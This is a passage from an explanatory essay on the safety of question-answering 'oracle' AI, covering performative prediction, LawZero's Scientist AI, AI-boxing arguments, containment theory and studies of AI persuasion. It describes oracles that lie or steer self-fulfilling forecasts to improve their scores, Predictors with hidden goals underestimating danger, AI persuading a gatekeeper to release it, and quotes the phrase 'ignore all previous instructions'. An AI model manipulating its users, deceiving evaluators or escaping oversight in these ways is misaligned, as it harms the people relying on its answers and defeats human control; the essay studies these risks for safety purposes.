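One approach is to forecast what will happen under each possible response. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak exceeds one half. In their simplified version, the outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. No single forecast can then be right, because a forecast above one half prevents the outbreak and a lower one allows it. The AI can instead give two forecasts, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it. Both stay correct whatever the government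 decides, provided that the forecasts affect the outbreak only through that decision.

An oracle that gives conditional forecasts can still influence which action people choose. Suppose a hospital will perform whichever of two operations has the higher forecast success rate. The first succeeds half the time and the second a quarter of the time. If the oracle is honest, surgeons perform the first, and its expected squared error is 0.25. If it claims that the first succeeds only 20% of the time, they perform the second, where its honest forecast of 25% has an expected error of about 0.19. The lie improves its score, and nobody discovers it because nobody performs the better operation. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published an abstract version of this example in 2010. Boeken and colleagues have since proved more generally that if designers know nothing about how forecasts affect people's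 choices, the usual scoring rules cannot guarantee honest conditional forecasts, even for the action people end up taking.

Hudson's remedy is to make two or more oracles compete. Each oracle's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. An easy-to-predict operation then gives neither oracle an advantage, since both find it equally easy. In the hospital example, if both oracles claim 20% for the better operation, one of them can gain by switching to the true figure of 50%. If the hospital goes by the more favourable forecast for each operation, it will now choose the better one. The honest oracle then scores higher, because its expected error is 0.25 and its rival's is 0.34. Hudson proved that no other kind of scoring rule can achieve this result without favouring some outcomes over others. Such incentives for honesty are therefore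 unlikely to appear by accident, and developers would have to build them in.

In Hudson's experiments, small models predicted the results of eight possible actions, each with eight possible outcomes. Models without the competition became better at predicting the outcome of whichever action the user chose, but worse at predicting outcomes across all the actions, and the user's benefit stopped growing. With the competition, both accuracy and the user's benefit kept rising. The competition also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it.

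Hudson deliberately trained the models in a way that rewarded influence, so the results are evidence that the remedy works when the incentive exists, but they don't show how often ordinary training would create one. The proof assumes that all the oracles know the true probabilities and want only a good score. Two oracles that both wanted to escape would still have a reason to cooperate.

Other proposals change what the oracle is rewarded for. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, in a model that allows for audits. Boeken and colleagues propose keeping only the first part of the penalty, (p − f)², and dropping the part that depends on how predictable the event is. The 5% and 99% forecasts for the bank would then both receive a penalty of zero, and the oracle would gain nothing by causing the run.

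Calculating that penalty, however, requires an estimate of the true probability p. The method that Boeken and colleagues propose needs at least two outcomes produced under the same conditions, and many more for a precise estimate. This is realistic for a forecast that applies to thousands of similar loans, but whether a particular bank fails in a particular month can be observed only once.

Oesterheld and colleagues discuss methods in which the oracle takes people's reaction as given while it adjusts its forecast. The operators publish a forecast, see what happens, correct the forecast and repeat. For the company that would earn 6 in silence, the published forecast would go from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88, and approach 10.5, where it is correct. The oracle never compares possible worlds to choose the one that suits it. With the bank, though, a low first forecast may settle at 5% and a high one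 at 99%, so the bank's survival could depend on an arbitrary first guess.

Heitzig thinks the real danger is the oracle's remaining freedom to choose among several self-consistent answers, because a capable system could use it to promote outcomes it preferred. He wants to eliminate that freedom. He sees no point in trying to eliminate the answer's influence, since people consult an oracle to be influenced by its answer.

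His oracle reports a set of probabilities, which it calculates by a fixed rule. In his example, a start-up founder asks how likely her company is to succeed. With no forecast, the chance is 40%, but forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true, because investors and staff respond to what they hear. The calculation begins with 40% and adds the probability that would result if people heard 40%, which is about 31% because hearing it would discourage them. It then keeps adding the probability that would result from each answer somebody could extract from the set so far, until nothing new appears. Whichever part of the answer the founder acts on, the resulting probability will still lie within the set.

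In this example the set covers everything from 10% to about 26%, with a few isolated values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because a process that starts at 40% drifts downwards and never reaches them. Heitzig also describes a version that includes every self-consistent forecast, but its answer, "between 10% and 90%", would not help the founder much. The designers must choose between the versions beforehand.

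The answer can be a single interval if people respond smoothly to forecasts, a higher forecast never lowers the resulting probability, and people never react more extremely to a range than to the individual values in it. The interval runs between the probability if the AI says nothing and the value where repeated forecasts would settle. If a bank has a 7% chance of failing when the AI says nothing, and repeated forecasts would settle at 5%, the AI would answer "5% to 7%".

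Heitzig offers the rule as a possible addition to Scientist AI, the programme behind *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). The programme aims to train an AI with no stake in its answers. He leaves open how the oracle should learn people's reactions to answers it never gives. The founder hears only one answer, so only that answer's outcome can be observed. For the others, the calculation relies on the oracle's own estimates, which an oracle with a hidden preference could distort without breaking the rule.

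## The proposal to train an AI with no stake in its answers

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is the most developed current version of the answers-only view. His team wants to train a system that never acquires any preferences about the world, whereas the oracle designs of 2012 and 2017 are meant to contain or disarm an AI that has already been built and may want to escape.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system with two parts. A world model generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. The paper suggests that scientists could use the system to speed up research, companies could use it to check the actions that an AI agent proposes to take, and AI researchers could use it to help build still more intelligent systems safely. In June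 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to develop the idea. According to Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he rejects the view that people must either build agents or give up AI's benefits.

In *The Scientist AI*, a later overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues break agency into three components. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Each component is a matter of degree, and Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one greatly reduces the danger. A paralysed AI has no affordances, so its goals don't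 matter. The Scientist AI can still give answers, so its safety depends mainly on having no goals.

LawZero blames current training methods for giving AI systems goals that nobody chose. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing their own goals, and then reward it for answers that people approve of. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which Bengio and 15 co-authors released in mid-2026, proposes changing both the data and the reward.

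### Separating "someone claimed X" from "X"

The first step is to rewrite the training data. For example, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. An ordinary language model learns to continue such text. The Scientist AI's dataset would instead record that the Flat Earth Society made this statement in 2025, which is true whether or not the Earth is accelerating. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that if someone flooded the internet with similar claims, the system would learn more about the people who make them but would have no particular reason to believe them.

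LawZero calls this contextualization. Only direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of executed programs count as facts. Everything else becomes a "communication act", a record of who said what, where and when. Even "Hello!" can go into the dataset, as the fact that a particular person said it.

The truth of a claim then becomes a latent variable, something the system has to infer because nobody has observed it directly. Whenever the data contain "A claimed X", a component called the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. The system therefore practices judging truth even in subjects where the dataset contains few measurements.

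The team expects training to favor truth over imitation because the truth usually explains more. If a compound lowers blood pressure, that one fact explains reports from many laboratories in several languages, which would otherwise need separate explanations. This is an assumption, and the team recommends testing it. It looks safest where independent observers could have noticed an error, and weakest where everyone learned the same mistake from the same textbook.

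The team says what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. This is a large gap, because an automated process would have to sort an enormous amount of text, some of it hard to classify. A table of medical trial results, for example, contains measurements reported by researchers, who occasionally invent data. If the process labels the table as fact, the system has to treat any invented data as real observations. If it labels every published table as a claim, the system has few facts left to learn from outside mathematics and computing. The team expects some errors and recommends checks on data quality and greater caution in the system's answers.

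### What the Predictor tries to match

The second step is to train the Predictor, the component that only assigns probabilities to statements. Its target is a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a statement deserves once somebody has combined an initial estimate, called the prior, with the evidence. For a claim X and some data,

P(X | data) = P(data | X) × P(X) / P(data).

Suppose that one in ten compounds of a certain type lowers blood pressure, and that manufacturers issue press releases claiming success for 90% of the compounds that work and 60% of those that don't. A press release saying that a compound works then raises the probability that it does from 10% to only about 14%. Suppose instead that the claim comes from an independent trial team, and that such teams report success for 90% of the compounds that work and 5% of those that don't. The same claim then raises the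 probability to about 67%. A system that had lost track of the claim's source could not distinguish these two cases.

The Scientist AI starts with a prior over possible causal models of the world, which favours those with shorter descriptions. Using the rule to update this prior on the whole dataset gives a posterior, written Pₙ, which assigns a probability to every statement the system can consider. No computer could calculate Pₙ exactly, so the developers train a neural network to approximate it. The Predictor can answer immediately, or it can first have the Explainer suggest relevant statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor then judges each statement and averages over the results.

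Pₙ can be wrong if the data are poor. Bengio and colleagues call it honest only in the sense that the prior, the range of models considered and the data determine every answer, regardless of what anyone wants the consequences to be. Pₙ is also the only best solution to the training objective. They argued in 2025 that more computing power should therefore make a Scientist AI safer as well as more accurate, whereas experiments suggest that current systems become more prone to deception when developers use more computing power to train them.

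### Training that ignores consequences

An accurate forecaster can still have a stake in the result, like the oracle that scores best by announcing a bank run. The team proposes consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of the Predictor's answers never count for or against it. The developers fix the dataset before training begins and score the Predictor only on how well its probabilities fit the data. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also excludes a less obvious kind of feedback, in which developers release several versions of a model and keep the one whose forecasts turn out best. Events after release can enter the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

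The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its answers. For example, it can estimate how depositors would react if it announced that a bank was likely to fail. But training does not reward it for preferring one reaction to another.

To make this precise, the team imagines swapping every possible future with another that shares the same past and is equally probable under the prior. A consequence-invariant training process treats a Predictor and its counterpart under this swap in exactly the same way. A training process that rewarded one future over an equally probable one would fail this test.

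The team illustrates the idea with a counter that moves one step left or right along a number line each turn. The Predictor's published forecast influences the direction, and within limits any forecast it publishes comes true. A Predictor with the goal of getting the counter to +10 could forecast "probably right" whenever the counter was below +10 and "probably left" whenever it was above. These forecasts would all be accurate, so testing their accuracy would not reveal that the Predictor was steering the counter. But the world in this example is symmetric about zero. If a Predictor respects that symmetry and pushes the counter right at +5, it must push it left at −5, so it cannot steer towards +10 from every position.

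But it could steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has and whether the system's language can express them, which the team does not analyse. The condition applies to the process that corrects the Predictor's errors during training. It does not require every partly trained Predictor to respect the symmetry, since a network with random errors will not. The team also concedes that the condition would be difficult to verify from a system's answers alone.

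### Withholding a risky answer

A system with no preferences does not care whether people are safe. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the design yields "neither sycophant nor schemer", but the system is not motivated to do good either. The third step therefore adds a guardrail, which is part of a surrounding program that people can read and audit.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates the chance at 55%. Before releasing that figure, the program uses the Predictor to estimate how likely releasing it is to lead to a harm on the designers' list, and how likely the same harm is if the system gives no answer. If the first probability is 30%, the program withholds the answer and returns the symbol "noprediction".

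The formal rule compares the odds of harm with and without the answer. Suppose the chance of harm would have been 1% if the system had given no answer (an invented figure). Releasing the answer then multiplies the odds of harm by about 42, and the program withholds any answer that multiplies them by more than a set amount. This makes the guardrail sensitive to rare disasters, because raising a risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts as much as raising it from 1% to about 9%. When several forecasts would each come true if announced, the program can choose the least harmful one by written criteria instead of an AI's hidden preference.

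Limiting the risk from each answer does not by itself limit the total risk. If every answer could raise the odds of the same disaster by up to 10%, and the effects compounded, a hundred answers could multiply the odds by nearly 14,000. The team therefore has to assume, or establish separately for each use, that a guardrail based on a perfectly honest Predictor would keep the total risk acceptable. The rule also depends on withholding an answer being the safe option, which may not be true when a doctor asks about an emergency.

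Another weakness of the guardrail is that the Predictor estimates the harm of its own answers. If the Predictor systematically underestimates danger, the guardrail will let dangerous answers through. The 2026 safety theorem addresses this possibility.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Training a neural network involves chance, since it starts from random settings and sees the data in random order. The theorem concerns the probability that the result is a dangerous Predictor. The designers first choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor is dangerous if, even with its guardrail, it would raise the odds of that event by more than a chosen amount compared with a system that never answers. At every stage of training,

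probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

To define the two factors, the team sorts all possible Predictors into bands by their distance from the honest target. Predictors in the same band are about equally wrong, though about different things. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the settings are random. C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share within any band. The proof is short because the overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed the probability in the worst band.

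To illustrate with invented numbers, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training can make dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing.

The team expects R_shell to be tiny because serious harm takes many mistakes that fit together. It illustrates this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users severely, the Predictor might have to wrongly judge 100 messages to each user to be safe, or 10,000 in all. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

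That number depends almost entirely on whether the errors are independent. Suppose, in a smaller example, again with invented figures, that a disaster requires five misjudgements and one Predictor in 100 makes each of them. If the errors are independent, only one Predictor in ten billion makes all five, and a C_bad of 100 gives a bound of one in 100 million. If all five errors instead come from a single blind spot, such as a failure to recognise threats phrased as jokes, a Predictor that makes one makes them all. One Predictor in 100 then makes all five, and the same C_bad gives a bound of 1.

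The theorem does not assume that Predictors' errors are independent, because it defines R_shell as the actual share of dangerous Predictors, whatever causes their errors. People introduce that assumption when they argue that the share is small. The team offers a more careful argument from geometry. It treats a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question the Predictor could answer. There are vastly more of these questions than the Predictor must get wrong to cause the harm, so an arrow pointing in a random direction almost never lines up with the harmful pattern. However, the errors of real networks do not point in random directions. The team acknowledges that the argument could fail if the harmful pattern lies along directions in which Predictors vary easily, and a shared blind spot could be one of those directions.

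Nobody can directly compute either factor in practice. Researchers could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors within a band, but finding none would not establish it. The theorem is therefore most useful as a precise statement of what has to be true for the design to be safe. A reader who doubts those conditions can fall back on the simpler result that the system becomes safe as the Predictor approaches Pₙ, provided that an honest guardrail is good enough. But that result gives no assurance about a Predictor that is still some distance from Pₙ.

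### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers only harm that comes from goals hidden in the Predictor, not misuse, in which a person uses accurate answers to do harm. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access, and they think a public version might need only two rules. Users could ask only about facts, and they could not ask what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist in their position would make LSD.

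The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes. It measures danger according to Pₙ, the best judgement the data allow, so a hazard with no sign in the data does not count. It does not cover queries designed to trick the system either, although the team expects the system to have some natural resistance to them. For example, the instruction "ignore all previous instructions" would enter the system only as the fact that somebody wrote those words.

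The team also leaves out the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. This matters a lot in practice because checking the actions of agents is one of the three uses Bengio proposed in 2025, and others may have commercial reasons to go further. The theorem also doesn't cover several Predictors working together, or a dataset or prior deliberately engineered to produce harmful answers.

### Could the Predictor acquire a goal anyway?

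Some critics doubt that a system can understand the whole world without understanding itself. Its answers are part of the world, so a good enough Predictor will know that it can influence events. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no effect, an idea close to the counterfactual oracle. The 2026 design allows the system to know about itself. It treats a published answer as set from outside, and involves predicting what would happen if the system announced 5%, 50% or 99%.

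The team replies that knowing about one's influence is different from wanting to use it. That is correct, but Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to these "what if" questions is still an open problem. If the Predictor had acquired a hidden goal for some other reason, knowing about its influence would also make that goal more dangerous.

The AI might acquire a stake in its answers because training selects for accuracy. To predict people who make plans, a network may have to learn how planning works, and it could then use that skill to pursue a goal of its own. If it answered accurately throughout training, perhaps because good answers kept it in use, it would score the same as an honest Predictor.

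The team replies that such a Predictor could do serious harm only by underestimating danger on questions that matter to the guardrail. The design requires training to include a reasonable share of these questions, so training would penalize such errors and never reward them. This reply is strong if the Predictor has to lie often to do harm, but much weaker if a few lies are enough and training never includes those particular questions. In that case, the Predictor would remain in a band close to the honest target, and safety would depend on such Predictors being rare there. A hidden goal would also give the errors a common cause, which would make them fit together. The case for a small R_shell is therefore weakest for the danger the design is meant to prevent.

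A related objection is that a system may contain information that it never expresses. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A network might represent the fact that a piece of software contains a hidden way in for attackers, yet assign a low probability to the statement "this software is dangerous". In the Scientist AI, the Explainer has to write its reasons in ordinary language, and the Predictor's assessment of each reason feeds into the final probability. A plausible explanation that does not support its conclusion should produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises. The team acknowledges that this solves only part of the problem, because some of what a network represents may be impossible to put into words.

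### Results so far and the question of time

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* contains proofs and arguments but no experiments. The best evidence for its diagnosis comes from existing models. LawZero cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that training a model on text that mentions undesirable behaviour makes it more likely to behave that way. This finding supports the worry about imitation but does not show that contextualization would fix the problem.

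The team suggests testing whether a Predictor gives the same probability to a statement and its translation, and whether it distinguishes "X" from "someone claimed X". It also suggests retraining an existing language model with the new data and objective, then comparing its safety and accuracy with the original's. The full design starts from a network with random weights, so its builders cannot inherit the abilities of today's models. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components.

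The Scientist AI may arrive too late, because by late 2026 companies are already selling the agents it was meant to replace or supervise. Bengio holds that the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. By that standard, LawZero has to match the ability of the leading models with a method that nobody has yet tried at their scale.

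Bengio nevertheless told Fortune that he was increasingly confident the technical work could be done in a reasonable time, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). LawZero began with about $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany, which may pay for much larger experiments. In late 2026, Bengio also wanted companies, governments and the laboratories' own employees to stop developing ever more capable AI systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

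## The case that useful answers are already actions

Oracles and the Scientist AI both depend on a distinction between answering and acting. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that this distinction stops protecting anyone once people use the answers. Their argument appears in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

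They agree with the sceptics that an AI would be harmless if its owners buried the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. But a machine that cannot affect the world cannot cure cancer, so they call it "safe, but useless". People build advanced AI because they want it to change the world, and asking it to invent a new technology gives it an enormous opportunity to do so.

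### Alice's hands

Suppose the AI may talk to only one person, whom Yudkowsky and Soares call Alice. Her employers hope the AI will use her to give them technology no human could have invented. She will then have to do many things she doesn't fully understand. She might order unusual parts, assemble them in a prescribed sequence and switch on the result. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Alice is then serving as the AI's arms and legs.

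The danger in the argument about Alice comes from the work her employers want her to do, so it remains even if she follows every rule and never releases anything. Readers often take the argument as the narrower claim that a clever enough AI could talk any gatekeeper into releasing it. Yudkowsky and Soares think it probably could, and in informal text-chat games, a person playing a confined AI has persuaded a gatekeeper to release it.

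A driver who follows a satellite navigation system turn by turn acts as its hands in much the same way. This is usually harmless, because the system has no goals of its own and the driver can see when a direction is dangerous. Alice may be following an AI that does have its own goals, and she may be unable to tell when its instructions are dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking a superintelligence's invention to working out what an alien machine does when its makers have a strong incentive to trick you. They also mention a blacksmith who builds a refrigerator. He could follow the drawings perfectly without knowing what the refrigerator would do.

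The argument therefore needs two assumptions. The AI must have some aim that its answers could serve, and people must be unable to tell a harmful answer from a helpful one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI that wanted good outcomes could work in principle, but reject the idea that people could keep an unaligned AI in a box and still get good outcomes from it. The argument is a serious objection to the oracles of 2012 and 2017, whose designers assumed that the AI might want to escape. It applies to Bengio's Predictor only if his training method fails and the Predictor acquires a goal.

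### Whether talking is a narrow skill

Senior figures in AI once suggested to Yudkowsky and Soares that a very persuasive AI could convince the world's politicians to ban dangerous AI development. It would only have to talk, so it would need no robots or laboratory. In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, they reply that talking is not a narrow skill. To change a wary person's mind, an AI would have to foresee many possible reactions and find a path through them to an unlikely result. They doubt that this ability would be limited to dealing with politicians, and compare it to a system trained to drive red cars, which will also drive blue ones. If good arguments are enough to convince politicians, people can present those arguments now.

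*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, reaches a related conclusion from the theory of intelligent agents. It accepts that separating high intelligence from agency is theoretically possible. However, it regards a question-answerer as an agent whose actions are text if it deals with a persistent world, in which the effects of one answer are still present when the next question arrives. Such an agent has less control over events than one with a browser, because it can send out less and relies on its readers to act.

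If this oracle's goal is to keep its future prediction errors low, it has a reason to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Genewein and colleagues add that it has a reason to influence what people ask. For example, it could give dull answers about earthquakes and fascinating ones about tides, which are easier to predict, until its users lost interest in earthquakes. Its average error would fall even though every answer was true.

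That incentive exists only if the oracle's goal includes reducing its future errors, which episodic rewards and Bengio's consequence-invariant training are both meant to prevent. Calling text an action is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the action is dangerous. A radio weather forecast changes what millions of people do, and nobody worries about it because it isn't selected for its effect on their behavior.

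### What computability theory rules out

If some answers are harmful actions, operators need a way to identify them. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argued that no program could do this perfectly. They imagined a control program that blocks an AI whenever running it would harm people and otherwise lets it run. The program must do both, because blocking everything would be easy and safe but would make the AI useless.

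The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can answer this correctly for every program and every input.

Now suppose that somebody had written a perfect harm-checker. It takes any program with its input, always finishes, and always reports correctly whether running the program would harm people. To find out whether some program T halts on an input I, write a new program with two steps:

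1. Run T on I.
2. If T finishes, do something that harms people.

The first step is harmless because T only computes, so the new program harms people if and only if T halts. A perfect harm-checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T halts, for every T and every I. Turing proved that no program can do this, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

For example, T could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. To judge the combined program, the harm-checker would have to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, although the conjecture has nothing to do with safety.

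Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program at all, and conclude that nobody can perfectly contain it. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that engineers only need to judge the program they have built, not every possible program. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is completely predictable. Likewise, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

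Engineers already use formal verification, a way of proving mathematically that a program has certain properties. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that it works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They doubt that a machine restricted in this way could help with epidemics or climate change. The CSER researchers answer that even a very capable AI could be built not to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, but people mostly carry out programs that serve a purpose.

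The proof also doesn't apply to a checker that is allowed to be unsure. Such a checker could approve only the programs it can prove harmless. It would block some harmless programs too, which would make the AI less useful, but not necessarily useless.

It is harder to state what the checker should prove, since a proof cannot show how patients will react to a drug. The CSER researchers themselves warn that complex programs may have consequences that nobody can predict in practice. The danger of an answer therefore depends on what people do after reading it, which researchers can study by experiment.

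### How far text can change people's minds

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a model instructed to change their mind. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

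The average version of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. The models persuaded people mainly by filling the conversation with factual claims. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. In the most persuasive versions, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

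A second group of experiments compared AI with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. After practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, the debaters still moved opinions less than the AI did.

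The AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. They cut its replies from about 294 words to 55 and made it wait about a minute and a half before each one, and it then did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The large effect of such crude limits is encouraging for anyone who wants to make an oracle safer by narrowing its output channel. But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and it could have held thousands of these conversations at once.

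The AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The decline matters less if the AI needs its reader to act only once, on the same day.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, mostly among people who already supported the cause. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures, so experiments on opinions are a poor guide to what people will do.

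The evidence on whether AI can persuade people to donate money is mixed. In the experiments with expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. But *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that discussing a donation with a chatbot did not change how much people gave, although they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than a human adviser. The AI in the Save the Children experiment had explicit instructions to win donations for one charity, which may explain part of the difference.

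None of these experiments tested anything like a guarded box. The participants were not protecting anything, signing a petition is a small commitment, and human researchers told the AI what to argue for. The results show that text from today's models can influence many people a little and some people a lot, which is far less than the power to make anyone do anything. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in much of this research, sees little evidence so far that anyone is using such systems for large-scale malicious persuasion.

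### Following advice without understanding it

Alice only has to do what the AI suggests, not change her mind, so experiments on how readily people follow advice are closer to her situation than experiments on political opinions.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of this group reported following the AI's advice. So did 59.5% of a control group who had only chatted about their hobbies, which suggests that many people will say they followed almost any suggestion. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones. The advice was rarely harmful, so following it was not necessarily a mistake.

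Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how people respond to bad advice. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the main comparison, one chatbot argued for the correct answer in each of the first four conversations and another argued for the wrong one. If participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they later trusted the first chatbot 67% of the time and the second only 21%. Without that feedback, the chatbot that had always been wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right did no better, at 38%.

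People with access to a bad AI can do worse than people with none. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested people with a model that usually got the questions wrong. Without AI, participants admitted they didn't know in 44% of cases and answered correctly in 27%. With it, these figures fell to 3% and 9%, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Paying participants for accuracy raised the figures only to 8% and 16%. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. The 1,372 participants in their experiments accepted about 80% of the AI's wrong answers.

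Distrusting a chatbot doesn't always protect people from its bad advice. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), researchers asked people to secure a computer with help from a chatbot that gave bad advice. One participant insisted that ordinary people should not trust a chatbot with this task, but still followed its bad advice about the firewall. Another considered only the well-justified answers reliable, and then chose a short password based on a name. One participant explained that without the chatbot they would not even have known where to go, and someone in that position can doubt the advice but has no alternative to it.

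Some people already follow a chatbot's instructions in their daily lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis and told them, for example, to wait three or four hours. The users appeared to send the messages almost unchanged. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, and one wrote "it wasn't me". Severe cases of the problems the researchers looked for occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But users rated conversations with these problems higher than average, so an AI company that trains its models on user approval may be encouraging such problems.

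These studies support the claim that people will carry out instructions they don't understand, but not that every operator would. Most participants were members of the public or students, had a few minutes and little to lose, and often had no way to test what the chatbot told them. A laboratory handling an AI it doesn't trust could employ specialists and give them months to test its answers.

Warnings seem to help, but not enough to rely on. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), researchers warned users as a chatbot tried to manipulate them, and the share of its recommendations they followed fell from 72% to 54%. In a shopping experiment described in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 55.5% of shoppers chose a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted them, even though the researchers had labelled these products and told shoppers about the promotion. About 27% chose one when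 a chatbot merely listed the sponsored products first.

Quick feedback made a much larger difference in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. But Alice gets feedback on a new kind of reactor only after she has built it.

### Recipes and ciphers

An AI can also be dangerous if it tells the truth to the wrong person. The usual example is a recipe for a biological weapon. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly change how many novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

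We would expect this from Kelly's argument about thinking and work. A novice can have excellent instructions and still contaminate the sample. If the same is true of weapons, an answer is only a small part of the action, and the reader's lack of skill provides some protection.

The trial is good evidence about novices using the models of that time. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have the laboratory skills and may lack only the idea. The models of late 2026 are considerably more capable, and a trial with 153 people can miss a modest effect.

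Cryptography, the mathematics used to keep data secret and verify who sent it, offers no such protection. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had found cryptographic weaknesses with the help of AI and had told the US government about them. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but in a joint statement on 5 December they announced that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

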